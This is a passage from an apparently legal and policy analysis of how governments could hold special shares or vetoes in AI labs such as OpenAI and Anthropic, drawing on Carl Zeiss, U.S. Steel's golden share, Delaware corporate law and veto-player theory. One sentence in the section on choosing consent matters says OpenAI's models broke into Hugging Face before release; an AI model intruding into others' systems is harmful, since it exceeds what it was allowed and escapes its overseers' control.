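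Suppose the Thuringian minister wants Zeiss to build a factory in Jena rather than in Asia. The minister cannot instruct the company's managers or vote the foundation's shares, but can raise the matter with the Council. Both the minister and the Council's members may serve only the interests of the foundation and its companies.

The statute also prevents anyone from making some of the most tempting decisions. The ministers decide how to spend the foundation's grants, which go mainly to universities and research in the German states where the foundation and its companies are based, so they would have an obvious reason to demand large dividends. But the foundation may receive at most 14% of a company's profit, and only if equity finances more than 40% of the company's assets. If Zeiss met that condition and made a profit of €500 million, the foundation would get between €25 million and €70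 million. At an equity ratio of 20% or less, it would get nothing.

Selling either company is even harder. The foundation may sell shares or let in an outside investor only if the company's survival is in danger. Both ministers and all three Council members must agree, so any one of the five can block it. Pennsylvania's law similarly allows control to change hands only when the company or the trust is in serious trouble. That law came after a bitter public fight, while Zeiss had its rule in place before anyone made an offer.

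The two ministers can also block each other, because the Foundation Administration needs both votes to decide anything. In August 2024 the foundation added a procedure for resolving deadlocks. If the ministers disagree, either can ask the Council for a recommendation. They then vote again, and if they still disagree, either can ask the Council to make the final decision. The procedure does not apply to changes to the statute, which each minister can still veto. Separately, if the ministers cannot act at all, their powers pass to the Council after 60 days until the Administration can function again.

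The ministers cannot easily rewrite these limits. They may amend the statute only when circumstances have changed so much that a provision has become unworkable or clearly defeats the founder's intentions. The state authority that supervises foundations must approve the change. Any employee of Zeiss or Schott, and certain descendants of the founder, then have twelve months to challenge it in court. The right to sue is much narrower at Anthropic, where only the company and some of its stockholders can enforce the trust agreement.

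The Zeiss structure has avoided takeover fights like those at Volkswagen and Hershey. It has also shielded the managers of Zeiss and Schott from the threat of a takeover, which Klick and Sitkoff would count as a cost. An event study can't measure that cost because the two parent companies have no traded shares.

### A state beside, behind or within the mission body

In Pennsylvania the state was separate from the trust and could take it to court. In Russia the state was behind the foundation, and in Germany it is part of one. These arrangements affect who can refuse a sale and who has to explain themselves.

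| Company | Where the state stands | Who can stop a change of control | Who has to justify their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey in 2002 | Beside the trust | A judge, at the attorney general's request | The attorney general, in court |
| Hershey since the new law | Beside the trust | A judge, if the attorney general objects | The trustees, in court |
| Yandex from 2019 | Behind the foundation | The foundation, for stakes of 10% or more | Apparently nobody, at least in public |
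| Carl Zeiss | Within the foundation | Either minister or any Council member | Those who want to sell, who must show that the company's survival is at risk |

A government with a special share in OpenAI or Anthropic would also hold power alongside the mission body, but its position would be stronger than Fisher's. He had to tell a judge why he opposed the sale, so the trustees could answer him and scholars could later criticise him. With a special share, he could have blocked the sale without giving reasons, and the public might never have learned that he thought the trust should eventually sell some of its shares.

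Putting a foundation in front of the state might appeal to an American lab. The company could say no government controls it, and the government could avoid blame for unpopular refusals. But a board drawn from American universities would include people whose employers depend on federal research grants. Anyone judging such a proposal should ask who appoints the members, who can remove them, and what the government could do to their employers. The same questions apply to Anthropic's trust, since an administration could press the trustees to pick a successor it likes even if the government held no shares.

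A seat on the mission body gives the state the least power of its own. A government appointee would have one of about a dozen votes on the OpenAI Foundation's board, or one of five on Anthropic's trust. Like the ministers at Zeiss, the appointee would have to serve the body's purpose rather than the government's. A lab could therefore accept a seat much more easily than a veto, but the seat would be much less useful to a government worried about national security.

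Zeiss also had an advantage that the labs lack, because its founder and later reformers could settle in advance the questions most likely to divide ministers from the company, such as whether to sell it and how much profit to take out. Nobody can write a similar rule about which AI models will be safe to release in 2035. A government appointee would have to argue about each model with the other members, probably in private. And if California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation's directors for approving a release he thought was dangerous, one of the defendants might be a federal appointee.

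## Choosing the state's powers and writing them into the company

In June 2026 the federal government held back models made by OpenAI and Anthropic without owning a share in either company. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly warned Altman against releasing it without prior approval. The first American export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable worldwide for most of the month, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Anyone drafting a special share should first work out which decisions the government cannot already stop.

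### What a share would add

The government's formal system for reviewing models before release is voluntary. President Trump created it on 2 June with an executive order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models.

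Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the system matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a review window run by the government. A lab that had heard about Lutnick's warning to Altman might not feel free to decline.

Export controls are compulsory, but they mainly govern transfers abroad and to foreign nationals, so they would not normally stop a lab from using a dangerous model in its American offices with American staff. They also do not affect who owns the lab. If a foreign buyer tries to acquire it, the government can use the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses.

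That leaves some important gaps. The government has no general power to block a lab's sale to an American buyer on national security grounds, and antitrust law helps only if the sale would harm competition. The government also cannot easily stop a lab from moving its models and staff into a new American company, or from abolishing its mission body. A special share could cover all of these gaps.

The case for a share that controls releases is weaker, since the government held back models from both labs without one. A lab might still prefer a written veto to a phone call from the commerce secretary, because the text could limit the veto to certain models and require the government to give reasons. But the government would keep its other powers, and one administration cannot easily promise that the next will not use them.

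### The text that U.S. Steel accepted

U.S. Steel's golden share is the obvious American model for a drafter. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of the company for nearly $15 billion. Trump reopened the case and allowed the deal in June, on conditions that included $11 billion of investment and a golden share. According to press reports cited by the law firm Cravath, U.S. Steel was to issue a single Class G share that has no economic value and that the government cannot sell.

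Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the list of decisions that needed the government's written consent under U.S. Steel's June 2025 certificate of incorporation.

| Decision at U.S. Steel | Time limit or exception | Possible equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or waiving any part of the certificate | Changes the security agreement provides for | Changing the terms of the government's share |
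| Changing the name, leaving Pittsburgh, or moving the legal home abroad | None | Moving the legal home or main research site abroad |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investment | Depends on receiving permits | Cutting promised spending on security |
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Until 18 June 2027 for Granite City and 18 June 2035 for the others; temporary idling and events outside the company's control are exempt | Closing or selling a unit that does sensitive work |
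| Failing to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions | None | Ignoring federal advice about a release |
| Making a material acquisition of an American competitor | None | Buying a rival lab |
| Pricing steel more than 15% below a market index, on average over six months | None | Selling access to models below a set price |
| Taking direct financial aid from Japan's government | Commercial loans from state lenders; research in Japan | Taking money from a foreign government |
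| Reducing base salaries | Until 18 June 2030 | Reducing researchers' pay |
| Materially changing how it sources raw materials and steel in the United States | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers | Changing chip or cloud suppliers |

The list is a poor template for a lab, partly because it concerns steel and partly because the clause on trade actions goes beyond a veto. If U.S. Steel must follow a recommendation, the government can in effect order it to act. A lab that accepted the same wording for federal advice about its models would let the government run part of the company.

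The clause on the certificate is also very broad, because it covers every provision, including those unrelated to national security. If OpenAI had to increase its authorised shares before a funding round, for example, it would need the government's consent to raise the money. By contrast, the clause on sourcing might never stop anything, because managers will nearly always intend a change to benefit the company.

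The price clause seems to protect other steelmakers more than the country. If the index averaged $800 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel could not sell at an average price below $680 a ton without consent, even if its costs had fallen and its customers included arms manufacturers.

### What happened at Granite City

In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, which had about 800 workers. It then changed course. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the president had used his power to halt the shutdown.

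In a statement carried by TribLive, the White House gave a slightly different account, saying that the administration had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" and that Lutnick had delivered the message. David Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive, later denied any veto, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the company had restarted a blast furnace there because demand had risen, but accepted that it would need approval to close a plant.

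At an event a year after the deal closed, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share. He replied "a little bit", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He described the approach as "noses in, fingers out" and said that he or the president could settle a problem in a short conversation with Burritt.

These accounts mostly fit together if Lutnick threatened a veto and U.S. Steel backed down before he had to issue one. The threat probably worked, but it left no public refusal for a court or Congress to examine. Lutnick reportedly did much the same with Altman over GPT-5.6, when he had no share to invoke. A drafter who wants to prevent this should require the government to refuse in writing, with reasons, and let the company treat anything less formal as advice.

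### A veto, a director, or both

The government got both at U.S. Steel. On 20 November 2025, Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the Class G director (Trump, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors in July, so Shapiro became the eighth if nobody had left. One vote in eight rarely decides anything when the parent company chooses most of the other directors.

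A director is useful to the government mainly as a source of information, because a veto over model transfers is not much use if officials hear about a transfer afterwards. But directors owe their duties to the company, so the draft should state what they may report to the government and when they must leave a meeting. An observer without a vote could supply much of the same information, as Kolter's observer seat on OpenAI's company board does for the Foundation.

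The companies had announced that the government would appoint an "independent" director, and Trump chose a serving federal official. "Independent" may have meant only independent of Nippon Steel, so a lab should define the term. Appointing a serving official would also raise an ethics problem, because federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect the finances of a company whose board they sit on. The official might need a waiver, or Congress might have to create an exemption.

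A government director would reduce the mission body's power most at Anthropic. In the table below, all four directors whom the trust elects or nominates count as trust directors.

| Size of board | Trust's directors | Founders' directors | Government's directors | Can the trust's directors pass a motion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Yes, by 4 to 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | No, because 4 to 4 is a tie |
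| 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Yes, by 5 to 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Yes, by 6 to 5 |

More generally, suppose the trust has *t* of *n* seats, the government gets *g* new ones, and the trust gets *a* new ones to compensate. The trust keeps its majority if *t* + *a* is more than half of *n* + *g* + *a*, which simplifies to:

*a* > *n* + *g* − 2*t*

If the trust appoints four of seven directors and the government adds one, the trust holds only four of eight seats, so it needs one extra seat to keep its majority.

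However, the trust can fill only three of its four seats without the nominating committee's consent. If *t* is 3, the right-hand side is 2, and the trust needs three extra seats, giving it six of eleven. The drafter must therefore decide whether to preserve the trust's nominal majority or give it one that the founders cannot obstruct. It would be simpler for the government's director to take one of the founders' three seats, leaving the trust with four of seven, but the founders would have little reason to agree.

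Adding one government director would matter much less at OpenAI. If the Foundation still appoints all nine members of the company's board, its appointees would hold nine of the ten seats after the addition.

For most purposes, a veto over a short list of decisions, together with a board observer, seems better than a voting director. It gives the state a definite power over the matters it cares about without affecting the board majority. The main argument for a director is that nobody can list every important decision in advance, and a director can at least argue about the ones the list missed.

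### Choosing the decisions

A good consent matter names an act, an object and a person who decides. For example, a certificate could bar the company from sending the weights of a covered model outside the United States, directly or through a subsidiary, without the commerce secretary's written consent. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

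Anthropic would need consent to put a copy of such a model in a data centre in Frankfurt, but not to let German customers use a copy running in Virginia, because the weights would stay in the United States. Both the company and the government could work this out without asking a judge.

The drafter also has to define "covered model". It would be safer to write a public definition into the certificate, and require the company's agreement to change it, than to borrow the executive order's definition. The NSA already has to apply the order's definition, but the tests are classified, so investors could not know which models the veto covered, and the NSA could expand the veto by lowering the threshold.

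The strongest candidates for the list are decisions that are rare and hard to reverse:

- selling the company, or most of its models and computing equipment
- transferring the weights of the most capable models abroad or to another company
- moving the company's legal home or main research sites out of the country
- ending or replacing the government's share

It is harder to decide whether the veto should cover model releases. The government may have intelligence about how an enemy would use a model, and perhaps nobody at the lab can see it. But labs release models often, and officials would need the skill to judge each one quickly. A release veto also would not cover what a lab does with a model before release, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If the list includes releases at all, it should probably cover only the first release of a model above a public threshold.

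The remedy has to fit the decision too. Under U.S. Steel's certificate, an act without the required consent is void from the start. That works well for a merger, which a court can treat as if it never happened, but it can't recall weights that a company has already posted online. For transfers and releases, the company would also have to give advance notice, so that the government had time to seek a court order blocking them.

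### Which entity should issue the share

The government's share is in U.S. Steel rather than Nippon Steel, so it gives no influence over Nippon's foreign operations (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025, *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*). The reach of a government share in an AI lab likewise depends on which of the lab's entities issues it.

The veto fits most naturally in the operating company, because its board approves sales and its managers control the models. But the text must also cover subsidiaries and any company that later receives the models, as the cases of Yandex and Volkswagen illustrate.

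Putting the government's power in the mission body would be a mistake for most purposes. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor the LTBT has stock to issue, so the government would need a right written into the Foundation's bylaws or the trust agreement. A veto at the mission body would cover that body's own acts, mainly choosing and removing directors. It could not stop the company from sending model weights abroad, but it would let the government influence everyone the mission body appoints.

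A separate unit for sensitive work is the most modest option. OpenAI could, for instance, create a subsidiary to run its models on classified military networks and give the government a special share in that subsidiary alone. The share's terms could require American directors with security clearances and prevent the subsidiary's sale or closure. Foreign-owned defence contractors in the United States use somewhat similar arrangements to separate secret work from their parent companies.

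The mission bodies would find this easier to accept because the rest of the company would not change. But the parent would still train the models. It could release a model publicly the day after the subsidiary delivered it to the Pentagon, and the government's share would not let the government stop the release. A separate unit therefore suits a government that wants a reliable supplier, but not a government worried about what the lab builds.

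### Who uses it, and when it ends

U.S. Steel's June 2025 certificate required the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House said the share belonged to whoever is president, but the certificate's text does not fit that answer, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025).

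Naming one politician in a certificate is odd, and it encourages the company to please him personally. The decision-maker also changes on the day he leaves office, even though the security risk presumably stays the same. In November Trump handed the role to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, who keeps it as long as he works for the government unless the president directs otherwise.

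A certificate for a lab should name an office instead. The president could decide quickly and would answer to voters, but would find it easiest to trade consent for something unrelated. The Commerce Department knows export controls, but it courts investment from the industry. The NSA understands hacking but may want to keep software flaws secret for its own use. One reasonable choice is to let the commerce secretary decide after getting written advice from the NSA, and to require a report to Congress on each refusal. Two departments could disagree if both had to consent, as U.S. Steel's certificate seems to require under future presidents.

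The certificate should also state when the power ends. Lutnick called the U.S. Steel share perpetual, but some of the vetoes expire. The government can stop the company from closing Granite City only until 18 June 2027, less than two years after it saved the plant. The other plants are protected for eight years longer.

Giving each veto its own expiry date makes sense for AI, because a rule about models could become obsolete long before a rule about foreign ownership. A veto over releases might last three years and a veto over sales ten, with Congress able to renew either. The share itself could end if the lab stopped building models above the threshold. The company should then have the right to buy it back for a dollar, so that the government can't demand more for a veto it no longer has reason to hold.

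### Where the legal authority would come from

The U.S. Steel share depended on a foreign takeover. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets CFIUS review foreign acquisitions and impose conditions to address national security threats. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that the share is legally sound. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a threat exists, and the statute allows the executive branch to "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court let a company challenge the process as unfair, but the government can usually correct a faulty process by repeating it properly.

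None of this helps with a company that has no foreign buyer. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so CFIUS has nothing to review if either sells shares to Americans. The committee can also review some smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, so a Gulf fund buying a stake with access to technical information might let CFIUS impose conditions. But a condition has to resolve the concerns raised by that investment. Limiting what the fund may see would do that, while a permanent veto over OpenAI's releases has much less to do with the fund. An administration might try to impose the veto anyway, given how much courts defer to it.

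A lab could also volunteer to give the government a golden share. The Harvard article defends these shares partly because a government can obtain one only with the company's consent. Cooley and colleagues at the law firm Weil are much more worried. They think the precedent lets CFIUS "effectively nationalize" businesses with any conceivable link to security. Consent was real at U.S. Steel in that Nippon could have refused, but it would have lost the deal. A lab whose best models the government had just restricted would be in a similar position. Anyone judging such a share should check what else the government was deciding about the company when the company agreed to it.

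Even with a willing company, the administration would need authority to accept and hold the share. At Intel it converted grants under an existing statute, the CHIPS Act, into stock at $20.47 a share. There seems to be no comparable grant to convert at the labs. A clear statute would be much safer than an improvised deal, and Congress might have to settle:

- which agency may hold the share, and whether it may pay for one
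- which companies and decisions the power covers
- whether a company can refuse, and what compensation it gets if it cannot
- whether the new power overrides Delaware law and existing certificates
- how a company can challenge a refusal in court

The state's powers could also conflict with free speech rights. The Harvard article found no sign that U.S. Steel's terms infringed any constitutional right, but steelmaking does not involve publishing. A lab could argue that releasing a model, or deciding how it answers questions, is protected speech. It is unclear whether that argument would win, but a veto over a sale would avoid it.

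### Putting the terms into a Delaware certificate

Delaware companies can create a class or series of stock with almost any voting power. A single share can carry the right to elect a director, to approve specified decisions, or both, as long as its terms are in the certificate of incorporation or in a document filed under it.

A company can create a special share for the state in two ways. The board can propose an amendment to the certificate, which the stockholders then approve. Alternatively, the certificate may already let the board create preferred stock and set its terms by resolution, in which case the board can create the share in an afternoon. Boeing's certificate gives its board this power. Its preferred stock has only the votes provided by law or by the board's resolution, which can include votes on directors or "other matters".

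Once the share exists, the government could use a class vote to block amendments that harm its special rights, as the trust can with its Class T share. But Delaware courts read such protections narrowly. If the certificate mentions only amendments, the company may be able to remove the government share by merging into an empty shell whose certificate lacks one. U.S. Steel's text closes this gap by forbidding the listed acts whether done "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court relied on very similar words in 1998 when it gave preferred stockholders a vote on a merger that would have removed their rights.

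The vetoes should be terms of the share itself, because that makes it easier for the government to claim a class vote if anyone tries to weaken them. In U.S. Steel's June certificate they were in a separate article, and David Plotinsky, a former federal official, told S&P Global that the share was "just" the means of appointing a director. By November the company had adopted a new certificate. Trump's letter cites the same article for both the consent powers and the right to appoint a director, which suggests that the company had moved the vetoes into the terms of the share.

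Since 2024, Delaware has also allowed companies to promise a stockholder such vetoes by contract. A contract is easier to change and can stay private, but a company that breaks one may only have to pay damages. Either way, the government would be an ordinary litigant in a Delaware court, without CFIUS's enforcement powers. Bauerle Danzman, of the Atlantic Council, argued that even the U.S. Steel agreement left the government with relatively weak ways to enforce it.

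### Who would have to agree

At OpenAI, the company's board would have to approve the share, and stockholders would have to vote on any amendment to the certificate. The Foundation would also have to agree, at least in practice, and might have to notify California first.

At Anthropic, creating the share would take at least four of the board's seven votes, and the founders could also defeat any change to the certificate. If the board already has the power to create preferred stock, the founders lose that veto, but their three directors could create the share with only the seventh director's support.

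The trust might then have no say. It would argue that an eighth director harms the rights of its Class T share and so requires its vote. But Delaware courts have distinguished since the 1940s between changing a share's own rights and weakening its position relative to other shares. If the certificate gives the trust a fixed number of directors, the company could argue that the trust still elects as many as before. That argument fails if the certificate guarantees the trust a majority. A drafter should settle this by making the trust's written consent a condition of the deal, even if the law does not require it.

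Nasdaq also restricts new stock that reduces the voting rights of existing public stockholders, so Anthropic would probably want the exchange's view before agreeing to anything.

### Warning signs in a draft

The easiest problem to spot is a veto over "national security matters" that leaves the phrase undefined. Officials who cannot say which acts they want to stop do not yet know what powers they need. Under section 721 the president largely decides what "national security" means, and a Delaware judge asked to interpret it in a certificate would probably defer to him. The clause could then cover hiring a Chinese researcher, opening an office in Paris, or publishing a paper on the weaknesses of military AI.

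A veto over the choice of trustees may be the most powerful clause, though it looks modest. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. If every appointment and reappointment needed federal consent, an administration could empty the trust within about a year by refusing everyone, unless the trust agreement let trustees stay until they were replaced. It could also approve only people it liked, and so indirectly choose who elects the board. A veto over the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have the same effect more slowly.

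A veto over dismissing the chief executive is nearly as bad. An executive about to lose the mission body's support could keep the job by pleasing the government, perhaps by offering it a model the mission body considered unsafe.

Secret definitions are another bad sign. Parts of U.S. Steel's certificate depend on a security agreement that nobody has published in full. The companies' announcement also lists a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, but the June certificate does not list it separately, so the public cannot tell exactly how far it extends. A lab can publish the list of decisions that need consent even though some details of its security have to stay secret.

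Finally, the clause may affect others besides the company and the state. U.S. Steel's certificate restricts pay and plant closures, which unions also bargain over. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the security agreement was complicating contract talks at both U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, which had never signed it. A veto over one lab's prices or hiring could similarly affect rivals that had no chance to object.

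## When the vetoes conflict: deadlock and how to end it

Suppose a lab has issued the government a special share with a short list of vetoes, and the mission body has kept its current powers. The two will eventually disagree. The outcome will depend partly on whether either can do more than block decisions.

If a sale needs consent from both the government and the nonprofit or trust, and each has only the power to refuse, they can keep refusing for years while the company stays as it was.

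Besides vetoing a sale, the OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors with people who will propose one it likes. The state could still block that sale, but the Foundation would choose which sales the state could consider. A clause like U.S. Steel's on trade actions would give the state a similar advantage.

At Anthropic, the trust and the government would mostly control different steps. The trust acts through the directors it elects, who vote on a plan first. A government with a veto over sending model weights abroad could block a plan to run the company's best model in Japan only after the board had approved it, and by then the trust would have no further say. This produces fewer standoffs, but the company may already have signed contracts it cannot easily escape when the government refuses.

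### Why the fallback matters as much as the vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis devised a simple model of this problem to compare systems of government. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he uses the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree to a change. In the model, each veto player has an ideal outcome, and a change passes only if it is closer to every veto player's ideal than the status quo is.

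Imagine a scale for the release of an AI model. At 0 the lab does not release the model, and at 1 it releases the model without restrictions. The mission body's ideal is 0.2, which might mean access for a few hospitals and safety researchers. The state's ideal is 0.8, which might mean access for everyone outside certain countries. If *i* is a holder's ideal and *s* is the status quo, the holder accepts a proposal *x* when:

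|*x* − *i*| < |*s* − *i*|

| Status quo | Mission body accepts | State accepts | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0 and 0.4 | Anything above 0 | Between 0 and 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Anything below 0.5 | Anything above 0.5 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | Anything below 0.9 | Between 0.7 and 0.9 | Between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| 1 | Anything below 1 | Between 0.6 and 1 | Between 0.6 and 1 |

At 0.5, raising openness moves the outcome away from the mission body's ideal and lowering it moves the outcome away from the state's, so one of them will veto any change. The same deadlock occurs at any point from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.9, both want less openness, so they can agree on anything between 0.7 and 0.9.

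The rows for 0 and 1 matter most to a drafter. The holders have the same aims and vetoes in both, but they will agree on something below 0.4 if the model stays unreleased until they agree, and on something above 0.6 if the company may release it freely until they agree on limits. The fallback, meaning what happens without agreement, can therefore affect the result as much as the number of vetoes does.

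The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal, as Tsebelis (2000) shows in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. Suppose the status quo is 0.9 and one side makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the state makes the offer, it would propose 0.8, its own ideal, and the mission body would accept. If the mission body makes the offer, it would propose slightly more than 0.7, and the state would accept. At a lab, managers usually write the proposal, so they can often pick the point that suits them within the range both sides would accept.

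Counting the vetoes can be misleading. Anthropic's founders can also defeat many proposals. If their ideal were 0.5, between the trust's and the state's, their veto would make no difference, because they would accept anything that both of the others preferred to the status quo. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". But if the founders' ideal were 0.95, they would refuse any reduction from 0.9, and nothing could pass.

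### Where the model misleads

The model treats each decision separately, but real veto holders can give way on one decision in return for a concession on another. With the status quo at 0.5, the mission body might accept 0.6 if the state dropped its objection to publishing the results of safety tests. Money can also help, as it does at Volkswagen. It would help less at Anthropic, though the trustees might accept a bigger budget for safety research.

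The model also assumes that both holders know what each outcome would lead to, which nobody knows for a new AI system. Two holders who both want to avoid a disaster may seem to want different things only because they have seen different evidence, and another month of testing could bring them to agree without either making a concession. A holder can also claim to want something more extreme than it really does, in the hope of a better compromise.

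Distance on the scale is a crude measure of harm because it counts a release that is slightly too open as no worse than one that is slightly too closed. A mission body that fears an irreversible disaster would consider the overly open release worse, and might refuse deals that the model predicts it would accept.

Finally, a veto holder may be a group. Tsebelis shows that when a decision involves several issues, different majorities can form within a group that votes, so the group may accept small changes that a single person with views at its centre would refuse. The Foundation's board might therefore be more flexible than one trustee with the same average views.

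### When delay is the dangerous choice

Tsebelis points out that whether stability is good depends on whether one likes the status quo. This is easy to overlook at an AI lab, because refusing consent sounds cautious even when it is the riskier choice.

Delaying the release of a model is usually cautious, because the lab can still release it later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But if a release would fix a flaw that hackers are exploiting in the version customers already use, waiting for both veto holders to consent gives the hackers more time. A veto over releases should therefore exempt security fixes, and withdrawing a model should not require anyone's consent.

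Pausing training requires the opposite rule. The people responsible for safety should be able to stop a training run on their own, and any consent requirement should apply only to restarting it. If a pause needs consent, a refusal leaves the training running, perhaps while the model is behaving in ways its developers do not understand. A state that wanted the finished model for its military would have a reason to refuse.

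But during a long pause, expensive chips sit idle, researchers may leave, and a rival with weaker safeguards might finish first. If restarting requires both veto holders' consent, either could keep the company paused until it won an unrelated concession. The right to block a restart should therefore expire quickly unless the holder can point to a specific danger.

Delay is nearly always dangerous in an emergency share issue. Suppose a lab has $9 billion in cash and spends $3 billion a month. The mission body has 45 days to review new share issues, and then the state has another 45. If both use all their time, the lab runs out of money on the day it gets permission to raise more. Investors can calculate this too, so their offers will probably get worse as that date approaches.

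The exception is a share issue that would give a dangerous investor power over the company. A certificate could deal with both risks by letting the company issue non-voting shares, perhaps up to 5% of the company, to existing investors without anyone's consent.

Delaying the sale of a healthy company is usually cautious, because the business carries on under its current owners. Delay becomes dangerous if the company is failing, since the alternative to a sale may be a bankruptcy in which creditors have a large say over who gets the models. Carl Zeiss's foundation can sell its companies only when their survival is at risk. A lab could also treat a threat to its survival as a special case, by giving both veto holders less time to object when the company can show that it is about to run out of money.

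### Basho: a veto used to force a financing

Basho Technologies, a database software startup, regularly needed new money. In 2012 Georgetown, an investor controlled by Chester Davenport, held most of Basho's Series F preferred stock. Basho needed the consent of a majority of that series to issue any shares that ranked equal to or above it, so Georgetown could block almost any new investor.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC* (2018) describes how Georgetown used this right. In October 2012 Davenport refused to consent to a $10 million investment from a venture capital firm, and Basho agreed to borrow from Georgetown instead. The loan agreement let Basho draw up to $1.5 million a month and required Georgetown to pay within 15 business days. Georgetown paid the first request on time but took seven weeks to pay the second and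 nearly eight to pay the third. Davenport wrote that he was doing this "to force Management to cooperate".

In November 2013 Georgetown proposed a new financing and gave Basho's board 72 hours to accept. Georgetown would put in about $10 million, but only $2.6 million was new money, and the rest was the loan converted into shares. In a sale, holders of the new shares would receive three times their investment before other stockholders received anything, which for Georgetown meant about $30 million. They would also have the right to choose five of the seven directors.

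Another investor then offered $12.5 million on better terms. Davenport told colleagues that Georgetown would "play along with them until time runs out", and the investor eventually withdrew. By January, Basho's chairman feared the company could not pay its staff. Georgetown gave the board less than 20 hours to accept its deal, and the board accepted.

Basho never recovered and went into receivership in 2016. The court ordered Georgetown and Davenport to pay $17.5 million for the harm the financing did, and awarded another $2.8 million for what they and a colleague did afterwards. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

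The judge stressed that Georgetown would not have been liable if it had done nothing more than exercise its veto. A stockholder may normally use a veto selfishly, and must treat the other stockholders fairly only if it effectively controls the company, or at least the deal in question. Georgetown had control because it combined the veto with late loan payments, threats to sue Basho's leaders, misinformation, and influence over the investment bank that was looking for new investors.

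A government could combine its powers over a lab in a similar way. It could veto a share issue, delay payment on a defence contract and hold up an export licence, and then offer its own money in return for board seats. Each step might look legitimate on its own.

### Who owes a duty of fairness now

The lab's other stockholders might find it harder to sue than Basho's did. Under SB 21, a 2025 Delaware statute, a stockholder with less than a third of the votes is not a controlling stockholder unless it has a right to choose most of the board. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) describes two readings of the statute. On the narrow reading, the definition applies only to the statute's own rules about transactions with conflicts of interest. On the broad reading, it replaces the older test that the court used in Basho.

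Legal commentators disagree sharply about this. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)* (2025) argues that the definition has a limited purpose. A later post on the same site, *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), calls it "jaw-dropping" to claim that the older law on controllers survives untouched. The Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the statute as constitutional, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, but that doesn't necessarily make its meaning clear.

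The broad reading would leave a gap that matters for special shares. In *Contract Rights and Control*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025) note that Delaware now lets companies give stockholders contractual vetoes over decisions that normally belong to the board, but the new definition of control covers only the power to choose directors. They would also treat a stockholder as a controller when its contract lets it displace the board's authority over the decision in dispute.

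A government share with vetoes but no votes would fall into this gap. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of the company's directors, would clearly count as a controlling stockholder. If the Foundation and the government both blocked the same financing, the Foundation could owe the other stockholders a duty of fairness that the government did not. Stockholders would find it difficult to sue the federal government for damages anyway, unless Congress had allowed it.

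A drafter can partly close the gap by writing limits into the share's terms. For example, the terms could forbid the government from giving consent in return for money, stock or an unrelated favour. They could also bar the government from investing in the company for a year after it refuses another investor, unless the mission body agrees.

### What a Delaware court can do about deadlock

Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian for a deadlocked company if any stockholder applies. According to Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021), the court can act if divided stockholders have failed to elect new directors, or if divisions among the directors threaten the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot end them. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* reports a 2022 case in which the court refused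 to intervene because the company did not meet the conditions.

The best-known case under this section involved TransPerfect, a profitable translation company with more than 3,500 employees. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, who had once been engaged, were joint chief executives and the only directors. Elting owned half the shares, Shawe owned 49%, and his mother owned 1%, which he treated as his own.

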